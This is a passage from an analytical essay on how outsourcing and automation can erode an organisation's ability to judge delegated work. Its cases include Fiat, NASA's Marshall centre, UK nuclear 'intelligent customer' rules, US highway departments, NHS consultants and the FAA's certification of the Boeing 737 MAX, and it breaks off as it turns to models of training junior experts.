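The article mentions competence only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm it separately. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

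For high-risk systems in general, Article 26(2) of the Act makes the deployer responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support, as the guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. A deployer whose overseers had forgotten how to judge the work would arguably breach this duty. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, requires regular tests, or specifies how much practice an overseer needs, so a firm could appoint a well-qualified person and never find out whether she could still catch errors.

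Neither duty applies yet. The July 2026 amendments delayed the sections of the Act that contain the two articles, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The same changes, made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened the duty of providers and deployers concerning their staff's AI literacy. They previously had to ensure that staff were AI literate, but now they only have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Knowing how AI systems work is also different from knowing how to do the work they take over, so a course on AI would not have reminded the accountants to allocate depreciation differences.

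## Choosing what a firm keeps when it outsources

After clients and the tax office found errors in the accountants' reports, the firm's managers knew what kind of help to buy. A firm that has outsourced a whole technology may be worse off, because its staff may not recognise that a supplier's design is poor or that a better one exists.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know about related subjects. In one study they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP, partly because they already understood the ideas behind the code. Firms gain much of this knowledge as a by-product of their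 own research and manufacturing, so a firm that outsources the work also gives up what its staff would have learned from it.

### How a firm gets locked out

Cohen and Levinthal argued that if a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may never be able to use new knowledge there again, however valuable. They called this lockout and gave two causes.

The first is that the firm can't tell what it is missing. Suppose a company that makes electric bicycles gives up its own battery work and buys finished packs. When a new type of battery cell appears, nobody at the company can tell whether it matters. Managers therefore see no reason to invest in battery knowledge, which leaves the company even less able to judge the next type.

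The second cause is the cost of catching up. Suppose that keeping up with batteries costs the company €200,000 a year and brings in €250,000 through cheaper packs and fewer returns, for a gain of €50,000 a year. After five years away, the company would have to spend €1.5 million before it could earn that gain again, and recovering the money would take 30 years. These invented figures show how managers could be right not to return to a field, even if the company was wrong to leave it.

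Lockout is close to a firm-level version of the loop. The company loses practice when it outsources, gets worse at judging batteries, and has less reason to take the work back. But lockout doesn't require anyone to forget anything. A battery engineer could remember everything she knew in her last year of practice and still misjudge a new cell, because the field has advanced. The damage can also last without any further outsourcing. A locked-out firm can't afford to take the work back, whereas a worker in Huang and colleagues' model who found checking too hard could return to doing the task by hand.

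Hiring an expert may not solve the problem quickly. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that much of the knowledge a firm needs concerns its own products, routines and suppliers, and that people learn this only by working there. They cited research showing that new technical staff took a long time to become fully integrated, especially in product and process development. One expert may also be too few, since the colleagues she advises need enough background to understand her.

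Cohen and Levinthal's argument applies less to simple or slow-moving fields. If anyone can understand the outside knowledge without special training, a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to use it. The evidence for lockout is also limited. They tested whether firms' research spending reflected how much there was to learn and how hard it was to learn, not whether firms that left a field could return. They mention the calculator industry, where a number of firms left the market when electronics replaced electromechanical parts, but a firm that never had knowledge of electronics could not have lost it.

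### When suppliers become rivals

In a 1992 article, the management researchers Bettis, Bradley and Hamel linked outsourcing to industrial decline. *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* (Zirpoli and Becker, 2017) cites the article among work showing that outsourcing can hollow out companies and erode their capabilities.

The American consumer electronics industry declined in this way. According to *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?* (Fine and Whitney, 1996), the decline began after the Second World War, when American firms paid Japanese firms to fit components onto circuit boards. The Japanese firms used what they learned from assembly to develop components and then whole products. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, they took over production of transistor radios, then black-and-white televisions, then colour ones.

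On this account, the American firms suffered because their suppliers learned to compete with them. This can happen even to a buyer whose checks are perfect, and the American firms may have been able to judge every circuit board they received. A firm deciding what to outsource therefore has to consider both what its own staff will forget and what the supplier will learn.

### Lacking capacity or lacking knowledge

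Fine and Whitney distinguish two ways of depending on a supplier. A firm depends on a supplier for capacity if it could make the item itself but lacks the time, money, space or management attention. It depends on the supplier for knowledge if it lacks the skill to make the item.

They illustrate the difference with half shafts, which connect a car's transmission to its front wheels. An American carmaker made them for itself and for American and Japanese competitors. The American customer specified basic requirements, such as torque and how the part had to connect to the car. The Japanese customer also provided detailed tests that the design had to pass. If the design failed one, the customer's engineers guided the supplier towards an answer they already knew. A design engineer at the supplier explained that they knew it "because they make similar shafts themselves".

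The same buyer can depend on its suppliers in different ways for different parts, as Toyota did in the mid-1990s:

| Part | Who designed it | Who made it | Toyota's dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Toyota | Toyota, almost entirely | None |
| Transmissions | Toyota | Suppliers, for 70% of the volume | Capacity |
| Electronics | Suppliers | Suppliers | Capacity and knowledge |

Toyota was also beginning to build its own knowledge of electronics as they became a larger and more closely integrated part of the car.

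Fine and Whitney rank the skills a buyer might have. The most basic include finding qualified suppliers, writing a competent specification and verifying that the item meets it. Helping the supplier with technical problems takes more knowledge, and making the item in-house takes the most. This ranking counts against a simple version of the loop's third claim, since a firm may be able to check an item it cannot make. But the firm can check the item only against the specification, and someone has to know enough to write a good one.

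How much the firm needs to know about a part depends on how separable it is from the rest of the product. A bicycle tyre comes in a standard size, and a buyer can test it without the bicycle. An electric bicycle's battery, however, interacts with the controller that regulates the motor. In cold weather, the battery's voltage drops further when the motor draws a heavy current, and the controller may respond by cutting the power. The battery and controller could therefore each pass their own tests at room temperature, but the bicycle could still lose power while climbing a hill in winter.

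Fine and Whitney consider it safest to outsource a separable part that the firm already understands. They consider it worst to depend on a supplier for knowledge of a part closely tied to the others, because the firm then understands neither the part nor how to make it work with the rest of the product. They describe their views as somewhat speculative, and the half-shaft case rests largely on what one engineer told them. The distinction is useful for thinking about a decision, but it hasn't been tested as a rule.

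### Firms that know more than they make

A firm can stop making something and still keep learning about it. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied aircraft engine makers and the control systems in their engines. They found that firms whose products combine many technologies need to know more than their own production requires. This is because some technologies advance faster than others, which creates mismatches between parts, and because a change in one part can affect the whole product in unexpected ways.

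When digital electronics began to replace hydromechanical controls, for instance, an engine maker that bought its control systems still needed people who understood electronics to specify the new systems properly, test them and fit them to the engine. By employing such people, a firm can buy parts from specialists and still judge what it receives. This breaks the loop at its first claim, because the firm delegates production but pays its own staff to stay in practice. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (2001) argues that a firm's decision about what to make need not determine what it should know.

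The firm has to pay for both the part and the staff who understand it. Keeping those staff can be expensive. In Fine and Whitney's example, Toshiba's semiconductor business had about ten times as many experts in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, as an American business of similar size. Toshiba built advanced lithography equipment for its own research before it could buy anything similar. In a bad year, a firm may see cutting such a team as an easy way to save money, since little will go wrong at first.

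This expense may still be necessary when standard connections between parts let each supplier work separately. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity*, Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) looked at aircraft engines and chemical plants and concluded that dividing a product into modules does not by itself coordinate the knowledge or the organisations behind it. In *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, Takeishi found that Japanese carmakers got better results from outsourced design when they knew more about the component.

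It is less clear how engineers can keep this knowledge if they no longer design anything. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* cites research on teams of comic book creators, which found that people must understand knowledge deeply to combine it, and that scanning for information is not enough. The article suggests that, for this reason, following suppliers' work and monitoring new technology may not keep a firm's knowledge of components up to date. Zirpoli and Becker add that putting a firm's engineers in the same office as the supplier's doesn't help if they spend their time managing the project and never have serious technical discussions. Collins and Evans's idea that people can stay good judges by talking to practitioners would therefore apply only if they talk about the work itself.

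### Fiat's outsourced designs

By the end of the 1990s, suppliers were engineering up to 85 per cent of the components in Fiat's new models, measured by value. Fiat still designed engines, sheet metal, chassis and suspensions itself but outsourced most of the other major systems. It had engineers who dealt with dashboard suppliers but no facilities for designing dashboards.

Zirpoli and Becker studied Fiat for 15 years. Between 1997 and 2008, they conducted 79 interviews with managers and engineers from 19 companies, including 16 of Fiat's main suppliers. They found that Fiat's staff gradually lost their knowledge of components and began giving suppliers vague, incomplete specifications. The resulting designs often needed expensive changes later, which delayed new models. One manager said that "you cannot integrate components performances you know very little about".

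The damage began before there was anything to inspect, because a firm that can no longer specify what it wants has lost part of its ability to check what it receives. Suppose Fiat's specification for a dashboard leaves out how much it may vibrate at high speed. The supplier can meet every written requirement and still deliver a dashboard that rattles on the motorway. Fiat's engineers may discover the problem in a finished car, but by then it is expensive to fix, and the supplier can fairly say that it did what Fiat asked.

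Poor coordination could also explain Fiat's trouble. Zirpoli and Becker accept that a carmaker needs good ways to coordinate its suppliers but argue that these aren't enough. They point to Toyota, which was famous for how it worked with suppliers and also kept its own knowledge of components. The comparison is only suggestive, because Toyota and Fiat differed in many other ways. Fiat also overestimated from the start how easily its cars would divide into separate modules, which could have caused trouble even if its engineers had kept all their knowledge.

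The Fiat study is good evidence for the loop's third claim, although it relies on interviews and nobody measured how well Fiat's engineers could judge designs before and after the change. It gives less support to the fourth claim. Fiat outsourced more because its managers thought this was a good strategy, and they began to consider reversing it when results were poor. But they couldn't hire enough engineers or bring the design work back, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of lockout. Fiat eventually rebuilt some of its knowledge by doing more of the design work on selected models.

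### Firms that outsourced their patent work

The best large-scale evidence comes from patents. Before filing an application, someone has to search the prior art, which is everything already public that might show the invention isn't new. The search also shows which competitors are working on similar inventions. A firm can later use this knowledge to oppose a competitor's European patent, which it must do within nine months of the patent's approval.

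Reitzig and Wagner (2010), in *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing*, asked whether firms that left their patent filing to outside lawyers became worse at spotting patents to oppose. They collected data on applications from 1980 to 2001 by the 504 European firms that filed most often at the European Patent Office. In their main analysis, they used 6,154 annual observations of 373 firms to examine changes within each firm over time.

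A firm that went from filing all its applications itself to outsourcing all of them opposed about 27 per cent fewer patents, after the researchers allowed for the number of applications and other differences. But in a separate paper, Reitzig and Wagner found that firms turned more of their applications into patents as they outsourced more of the filing, so a manager who judged the lawyers only by their success rate would have seen an improvement.

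Which work firms outsourced also seemed to matter. Suppose a firm works equally on engines and brakes and outsources half of its applications. The paper estimates that giving the lawyers all the brake applications would reduce oppositions by about 15 per cent compared with doing everything in-house, while giving them half of each kind would reduce oppositions by about 8 per cent. Reitzig and Wagner take this as a sign that firms lose knowledge of work they stop doing, and that keeping some work in each field preserves more of it. This result held up less consistently across their checks than the main one did.

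Lost knowledge is a plausible explanation for the drop in oppositions, but the number of oppositions measures that knowledge only indirectly. It doesn't show how many weak patents a firm missed or whether its oppositions were justified. A firm might also have decided to fight fewer patents and cut its patent department at the same time, in which case outsourcing didn't cause the drop. The researchers controlled for how much firms outsourced the oppositions themselves, but they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out more complex differences between firms that chose to outsource and firms that didn't.

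The study also measured how well firms judged their competitors' patents, not their lawyers' work. It therefore supports the idea that delegating one task can weaken a firm's judgement in a related one. It doesn't show that the firms lost the ability to check what they had delegated, or that they outsourced more because of the loss.

### The Boeing 787

Boeing outsourced about 70 per cent of the 787 Dreamliner, a larger share than for any earlier aircraft, according to the researcher Bigelow in Innovations Report's *Outsourcing May Lead to Failure in Tough Times and Good*. She said that redesign costs and delays more than offset the savings on some components, and that Boeing had indicated it would outsource less on the next version.

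These problems could mean that Boeing had become less able to check its suppliers' work, but they don't prove it. If a part needed redesigning, Boeing's engineers might have written a poor specification or approved a poor design. The supplier might also have misunderstood a good specification, or two suppliers might have made parts that didn't fit together. Zirpoli and Becker note that most researchers attribute failures like this to complexity and poor coordination, but think this explanation overlooks lost learning.

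Incentives may have contributed too. Bigelow said that Boeing outsourced partly to win support for the aircraft in other countries, which could have led it to choose suppliers for reasons other than ability. Separating these explanations would require tracing individual faults to find out whether Boeing's engineers had seen the design in time and known enough to object. Without that, the 787 is better evidence that outsourcing a complex product can be expensive than that it erodes the buyer's ability to check it.

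Airbus and Boeing both outsourced mainly to cut costs, but Airbus brought the development and production of flight control systems back in-house and Boeing did not.

### Deciding what to keep for one product

A firm can work through its product part by part:

1. Could its own staff design the part today?
2. Can they specify and test the part separately from the rest of the product?
3. Is the technology changing so fast that it would be hard to return after a few years away?
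4. If the firm needs to keep the knowledge, what work will keep its staff in practice, and is that worth the cost?

The second question is close to the advice in MIT Sloan Management Review, which recommends that firms keep the activities that directly affect a product's performance and control those closely linked to them. Suppose that the electric bicycle company asks the first three questions before it gives up its battery work. It might reach these decisions:

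| Part | Staff could design it | Separate tests are enough | Fast-changing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres | No | Yes | No | Buy them |
| Frame | Yes | Mostly | No | Design it and pay a supplier to make it |
| Display | No | Yes | Yes | Buy it and test each new model |
| Motor controller | Yes | No | Yes | Design it in-house |
| Battery pack | Yes | No | Yes | Buy most packs but keep battery engineers |

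The company depends on suppliers for knowledge of tyres and displays, but this does little harm because it can test these parts separately. The battery is harder to test this way. A specialist can make packs more cheaply, but a pack that works well on the supplier's test bench may fail on a cold hill.

Suppose the company sells 20,000 bicycles a year and that two battery engineers and their equipment cost €200,000 a year, or €10 per bicycle. If a battery recall would cost €4 million, the engineers would pay for themselves by reducing the yearly chance of one by five percentage points. If they also saved money by choosing better packs, a smaller reduction would be enough.

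The engineers need to do more than manage deliveries. They could design and build a few battery packs each year, run them with the company's controller in cold weather, and use the results to write the tests that suppliers must pass. The company makes both city and cargo bicycles, so the engineers should design some packs for each. If they worked only on city bicycles, they might forget how a battery behaves under a heavy load.

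The company can test whether this is enough by planting faults in some of the supplier designs they review, such as a battery that loses too much voltage in the cold. If they miss too many, it should give them more design work before it buys more packs.

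## Keeping public bodies able to judge contractors and regulated firms

The electric bicycle company's engineers would build a few battery packs each year so that they could judge the thousands the company buys. NASA did much the same with rockets in the 1960s. At its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, a team led by the engineer Wernher von Braun kept designing and building hardware while contractors made most of the Saturn rockets that sent astronauts to the Moon.

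### Marshall's "dirty hands" rule

The team had learned to build rockets partly because industry had little interest in building them. According to NASA's *Origins of Marshall Space Flight Center* (2023), no company answered when the team, then part of the US Army, invited bids for the Redstone missile. The team designed and built the first 17 missiles in its own laboratories and trained Chrysler's staff before handing over the work.

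The later Saturn rockets were too big a job for Marshall's workshops, so in 1962 von Braun reorganised the centre to manage contractors. He insisted that technical staff "keep their hands dirty and actively work on in-house projects" chosen to update their knowledge. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* explains that he thought this work best prepared them to evaluate contractors' proposals and standards. The rule deliberately replaced some of the practice that delegation took away, the loss described in the loop's first claim.

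Von Braun kept up his own technical knowledge too. In 1967, he noticed in a weekly report what fuel pressure some engine tests had used, and he asked in the margin whether the pressure in one of the rocket's tanks could be lowered by 2 pounds per square inch.

Building prototypes also taught the engineers what things cost. Karl Heimburg, who ran the test laboratory, recalled contractors quoting three times what a job should cost, and Marshall replying that it would do the work itself. The threat was credible because Marshall could carry it out. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who can still do the task by hand doesn't have to accept work that she can't check.

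Marshall also watched its contractors closely. It stationed engineers at their plants and made the contractors send hardware to Alabama for testing, even if the hardware had passed tests at the factory. When Marshall took over the contract for the Centaur rocket, it assigned 140 people to a job the Air Force had done with eight. Testing accounted for half of the Saturn project's cost in labour and materials.

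NASA says that up to one-tenth of Marshall's workforce was assigned to supervise contractors from offices at the contractors' plants. People sometimes cite this figure as the share of work that Marshall kept in-house, but that share varied from one rocket to the next. For example, Marshall made the first stage of the early Saturn I itself, while contractors made the upper stages.

Most of the evidence that this system worked comes from people who ran it and were proud of it. Heimburg's story shows that Marshall could challenge a price, but nobody compared its record with that of a similar centre that did no in-house work. The close supervision and heavy testing might have caught most of the faults even without that work.

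The practice shrank after the Moon landings. Marshall's main job changed from developing hardware to overseeing contractors, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Marshall Space Flight Center*, and its workforce fell from 7,327 in 1965 to less than half that by the mid-1990s. William Lucas, a Marshall engineer and later its director, called NASA's decision to cut back on testing in the 1970s one of its costliest mistakes. Von Braun had seen another reason to keep expertise in-house. He warned that contractors would break up their skilled teams as their work ended, leaving Marshall's own staff to deal with anything unforeseen, according to *Between a Rocket and a Hard Place*, a chapter of Marshall's history.

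### The intelligent customer rule

NASA could decide how much expertise to keep at Marshall, but a company that runs a British nuclear site has less choice. Its licence requires it to have enough staff and money to operate safely, and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), written by the Office for Nuclear Regulation for its inspectors, sets out what they should expect of an operator that uses contractors. The operator has to remain an "intelligent customer", which means that it must be able to:

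- understand where and when work is needed
- specify the work
- set suitable standards
- supervise and control the work
- review the result and decide whether to accept it.

Suppose a contractor analyses whether a plant's cooling pumps would survive an earthquake. The operator's staff need to know why the plant needs the analysis and whether the method is suitable. They should also notice if the contractor has assumed stronger bolts than the ones holding down the pumps. But they don't need to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves.

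Some NASA engineers in the 1960s would have considered this too lenient. They argued, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, that only people as competent as those doing the work can oversee contractors. The British position is closer to Fine and Whitney's ranking, in which checking an item takes less knowledge than making it. Neither side offers a test of how much less an overseer can know than the contractor and still check the work.

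The guidance is stricter about who holds the knowledge. It favors the operator's own employees but allows contractors who have the same training and work under the same arrangements. A company building a new plant can't count the reactor's designer as part of its core expertise, even though the designer may know far more about the plant at first. The company has to plan how much of that knowledge to take over, and when.

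To test an operator, an inspector can pick a piece of contracted work and ask its staff to explain it. For the earthquake analysis, the inspector might ask:

1. How did you decide that you needed outside help?
2. How does this analysis affect the case that the plant is safe?
3. Where did the specification come from?
4. How did you judge the technical quality of the bids, and why did you choose this contractor?
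5. How did you monitor the work, and how do you know that the result is good enough?

The inspector also considers whether the operator could cope if a key person left. If only one employee understands the pumps, the operator should have a plan for replacing her. The operator's board should also check regularly that it still has the expertise it says it needs.

These questions could expose a reviewer like the one at the accounting firm, who could say only that a figure came from the software. But someone might explain the process well and still overlook the bolts, and a planted error would test for that more directly.

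### Road costs and state highway staff

If expertise makes a public body a better buyer, bodies with more of it should pay less for similar work. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) looks for this pattern in American road repairs, which state transportation departments plan and private contractors carry out. The study covers five resurfacing projects from each of the 50 states, all begun in 2018 or 2019. The average cost was about $368,000 per lane-mile (one mile of a single lane).

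They also surveyed 123 state officials and 211 contractors. Nearly nine in ten of the officials said their department was understaffed. Census figures support this, since state highway employment fell by about 20 per cent between 1997 and 2020 while total state employment rose.

| Difference between states | Difference in cost per lane-mile |
|---|---:|
| 0.63 more highway employees per 1,000 residents | about 16% lower |
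| Stronger belief that consultants raise costs (by one standard deviation) | 19% higher |
| One more expected change to the contract during the work | $25,000 higher |
| Staff rated neither high nor low quality, instead of moderately high | 29% higher |

The estimates account for factors such as climate, wages and project size. The consultants in the second row often draw up the plans that contractors bid on. The cost figures exclude the consultants' fees, so any effect they have on costs must come about in another way. The survey suggests that incomplete plans could be one cause. If a plan doesn't say how much damaged asphalt the contractor must remove, bidders raise their prices to cover the risk. If the damage turns out to be worse than expected, the department has to renegotiate when it can no longer easily switch contractors.

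The evidence for a link with staffing is weaker than the 16 per cent figure suggests. If staffing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. The gap also disappeared in a smaller set of 94 projects when the researchers adjusted for the department's own cost estimates. That adjustment may go too far, because a badly staffed department could write a poor plan that raises both its estimate and the final price.

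The result for consultants is statistically stronger, but it measures people's beliefs about consultants, not how much work they do. Officials who know that their roads are expensive may be more inclined to blame consultants. Only about 13.5 per cent of the officials contacted and 3 per cent of the contractors responded, and some states' figures come from one person's answers. The rating of staff quality was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tested 79 survey measures.

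In a preliminary analysis of road resurfacing in California, Liscow and colleagues compared projects overseen by different state engineers. They estimated that replacing an engineer whose projects cost more than those of 95 per cent of colleagues would save about $220,000 per project if the replacement were typical. California resurfaces about 60 stretches of road a year, so the researchers put the possible saving at over $13 million. This suggests that the buyer's own staff matter even when a contractor does all the building, although it doesn't show whether the better engineers are better at spotting faults or just at negotiating.

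The road study supports the third claim, that a less capable buyer pays more. It also gives slight support to the fourth, because both officials and contractors said that departments used more consultants after good employees retired or left. But the departments lost those skills when employees left, not by delegating work, and the study compared states at one time instead of following them through the whole cycle.

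### Public transport projects

*Put Transit Staff in Charge of Their Own Projects*, by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that transit agencies that outsource project management lose the ability to oversee it, so each project depends more on consultants than the last. It contrasts them with the agencies that built rail systems in Washington, Atlanta and San Francisco between the 1970s and the 1990s, which had hundreds of engineers and project managers on staff.

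The Transit Costs Project at New York University has made a similar case by comparing the costs of rail projects and interviewing people who worked on them. *How Consultants Drive Up Transit Construction Costs* (Ionescu, 2023) summarises the Transit Costs Project's argument that American agencies rely too heavily on consultants, which weakens the public sector and makes projects more expensive. The project's researchers interviewed 66 experts from several countries for a later study, *How to Improve Domestic High-Speed Rail Project Delivery* (2024).

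Interviews can reveal how a consultant's mistake got past an agency, but they can't easily show how much the mistake added to the project's cost. UC ITS's *Getting Back on Track*, a University of California study of five rail projects, found that agencies lacked experience and expertise. It also identified poor coordination, costly consultation with the public, inefficient contracts and overdesigned projects as causes of high costs. An agency with excellent engineers could still overspend for any of those reasons.

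### Whether using consultants creates demand for more

English hospitals provide the closest statistical test of whether delegation reinforces itself. *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick, Alvarado and two co-authors, 2022) used four years of National Health Service data to test whether hiring management consultants leads to more hiring later. Hiring consultants was associated with higher future demand for them and with lower efficiency.

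NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, each spent an average of £1.2 million a year on consultants. That would pay for about 20 managers, according to the University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS*.

The loop would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. Suppose a trust spends £2 million on consultants this year and £2.5 million next year. Its managers may have forgotten how to plan a reorganisation, which would fit the loop. But the trust may be halfway through a three-year merger that needed outside help from the start. The consultants may have used the first job to sell a second, or the managers may want an outside firm's backing for an unpopular decision. Any of the last three explanations would make one year's spending a good predictor of the next year's, even if nobody had lost a skill.

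Inefficient trusts might also be more likely to call in consultants, which would make consultants look harmful when they were only a response to trouble. In an earlier study, the team tested for this by checking whether consulting or inefficiency came first. According to a University of Bristol briefing (2018), inefficiency did not lead to the use of consultants. This makes that explanation less likely, but a merger could still raise both spending on consultants and other costs.

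The strongest evidence against attributing the result to lost skill comes from members of the same team. In *Beyond hollowing out*, Kirkpatrick, Veronesi and colleagues (2023) followed 125 English public hospitals for six years and did not find that consultants were replacing managers. If hospitals kept their managers, a loss of in-house expertise is a less likely explanation for their growing demand for consultants.

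The managers may have stayed but lost practice at the difficult work because they did less of it. Researchers could test this by planting errors in consultants' reports, such as a savings forecast that counts the same closed ward twice, and checking whether managers catch them. So far, the hospital studies suggest that hiring consultants can lead hospitals to hire them again, but not that lost skill is the reason.

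### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

A public body may also delegate the checking itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part. American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of this work on its behalf.

Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company to act for it, and they reported to FAA specialists. Since 2009 it has authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing has managed the employees who act for the agency. This saved the FAA work but gave its specialists less direct contact with the people doing the checks. That could matter because, on Collins and Evans's account of expertise, people who don't do the work need such contact to remain good judges of it.

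The certification of the 737 MAX went roughly as follows:

1. In 2012, Boeing applied to amend the certificate of the existing 737, so the review concentrated on what was new or different.
2. Boeing wrote certification plans that listed the rules each change had to meet and how the company would show that it met them.
3. The FAA decided which plans its own engineers would approve and which it would leave to Boeing's authorised employees. By November 2016, it had left them 79 of 91, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.
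4. Boeing's engineers carried out tests and safety analyses, and its authorised employees approved the delegated parts for the FAA.
5. FAA engineers reviewed the parts they had kept, and the agency certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Two of these aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor had activated flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

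### What the FAA's engineers did not know

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. The software countered this by moving the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The original design operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

In 2016, Boeing extended the MCAS software to low speeds and let it move the tail repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

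In a 2020 report on the certification, the inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision. But key certification engineers, and the officials who decided what training pilots would need, said they didn't. Boeing had earlier presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would rarely operate, so the FAA had not focused on it in its review.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion in 2019. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that didn't share it with each other. The panel didn't consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself.

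### Missing expertise, withheld information and pressure

The MAX case offers some evidence that the FAA lacked expertise, but it doesn't prove that the agency delegated so much that it forgot how to check. The joint review raised concerns about the number and experience of the staff in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, and The New York Times reported in 2019 that turnover had left two relatively inexperienced engineers overseeing the early work on MCAS. A more experienced engineer might have asked sooner what would happen if the sensor failed.

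The FAA's problem looks more like experienced staff leaving than like the remaining staff losing their skills. None of the official reviews tested whether the agency's engineers had become worse at finding errors, or whether delegation was to blame.

Even an excellent engineer would have struggled to judge the final version of MCAS from a description of the first. In its final report in 2020, the US House transportation committee accused Boeing of withholding crucial information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

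Pressure could also stop someone who saw a problem from acting on it. The House report cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The report also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. In those cases the specialists could see the problem, so more practice would have changed little.

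Delegation also grew for political reasons. Congress had encouraged the FAA to make more use of manufacturers' employees so that it could certify aircraft faster. The MAX is therefore poor evidence for the fourth claim, because the FAA didn't delegate more in response to losing skill. It is much better evidence that a regulator can keep the right to refuse a design while knowing too little about the design to use that right.

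### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its main changes dealt with all three problems:

| Problem | Change in the law | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | Authorised money to recruit specialists, including software and human-factors experts | New staff may lack experience with real designs |
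| Withheld information | Required manufacturers to disclose systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command | The FAA's staff may not recognise what a disclosure means |
| Pressure | Required the FAA to approve the employees who act for it, and introduced penalties for interfering with them | Boeing still pays and promotes those employees |

The law also barred the FAA from delegating decisions about a critical system until the agency had examined the assumptions about how pilots would behave. This requirement targets the four-second assumption and gives the agency's engineers regular practice at one of the judgements that mattered most.

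In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, making retaliation against the unit's members less likely but still possible. The basic arrangement remains in place, and in 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years from June.

The FAA has been more cautious about the final inspection of each finished aircraft. It took over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it decided to let Boeing do some of it again, with FAA and Boeing staff issuing the safety certificates in alternate weeks.

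Taking turns keeps the FAA's inspectors in practice, as the practice schedule would for the law firm. It also lets the FAA compare their results with those of Boeing's staff. If the aircraft are alike and FAA inspectors find 30 defects in their weeks while Boeing's staff find 15 in theirs, the FAA has reason to suspect that Boeing's staff are missing some.

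## Training new experts and rebuilding lost expertise

Alternating weeks will keep the FAA's current inspectors in practice, but those inspectors will eventually retire, and their successors will need somewhere to learn the work. The lawyer can notice a missing clause because she spent years drafting routine contracts for more experienced colleagues. Routine contracts are also the easiest work for a firm to give to an AI system. Checking could therefore get worse from one generation to the next even if nobody forgets anything.

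Economists have modelled this in several ways, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they assume people become experts.

### Learning beside an expert

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) assumes that people acquire much of their expertise by working with someone who already has it, because nobody can write all of it down. In his model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices doing routine tasks for an expert, and the second half as experts exactly as skilled as the person they worked for. Machines can do some of the routine tasks, but every expert still needs more than one novice.

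Suppose there are eight novices and eight experts, and the experts' skills range from 1 to 8. If each working expert needs four novices, only the best two experts can find enough staff, and the next generation, trained by those two, has an average skill of 7.5. If machines take over half of the routine work, each expert needs only two novices, so the best four experts can work and the average is 6.5. Every novice still has a job, and output rises at first. The new generation is still better than the old one, whose average was 4.5, but the improvement is smaller because half of the novices learned from weaker experts.

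Novices would pay to work for the best experts because it would raise their later earnings. But in the model they have no savings, and they can't borrow against knowledge because a lender can't verify or repossess it. They can pay only by accepting low wages, and automation makes their work less useful to the experts they most want to learn from.

Automation could also speed up learning if it let experts take on more projects. An expert who moved from one project with four novices to three projects with two novices each would teach six people instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on whether technology changes whom juniors learn from. He has more evidence for his assumption that working near experts helps novices learn. In one study he cites, younger engineers at a large American company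 received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

If Ide is right, a law firm can't judge its training by the number of trainees it hires. It might hire as many as before and still produce weaker reviewers, because its best partners now use AI instead of trainees, and the trainees work for the other partners.

### Lost practice and recorded corrections

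Catalini and colleagues put more weight on what juniors do than on whom they do it with. They express the Missing Junior Loop as an equation:

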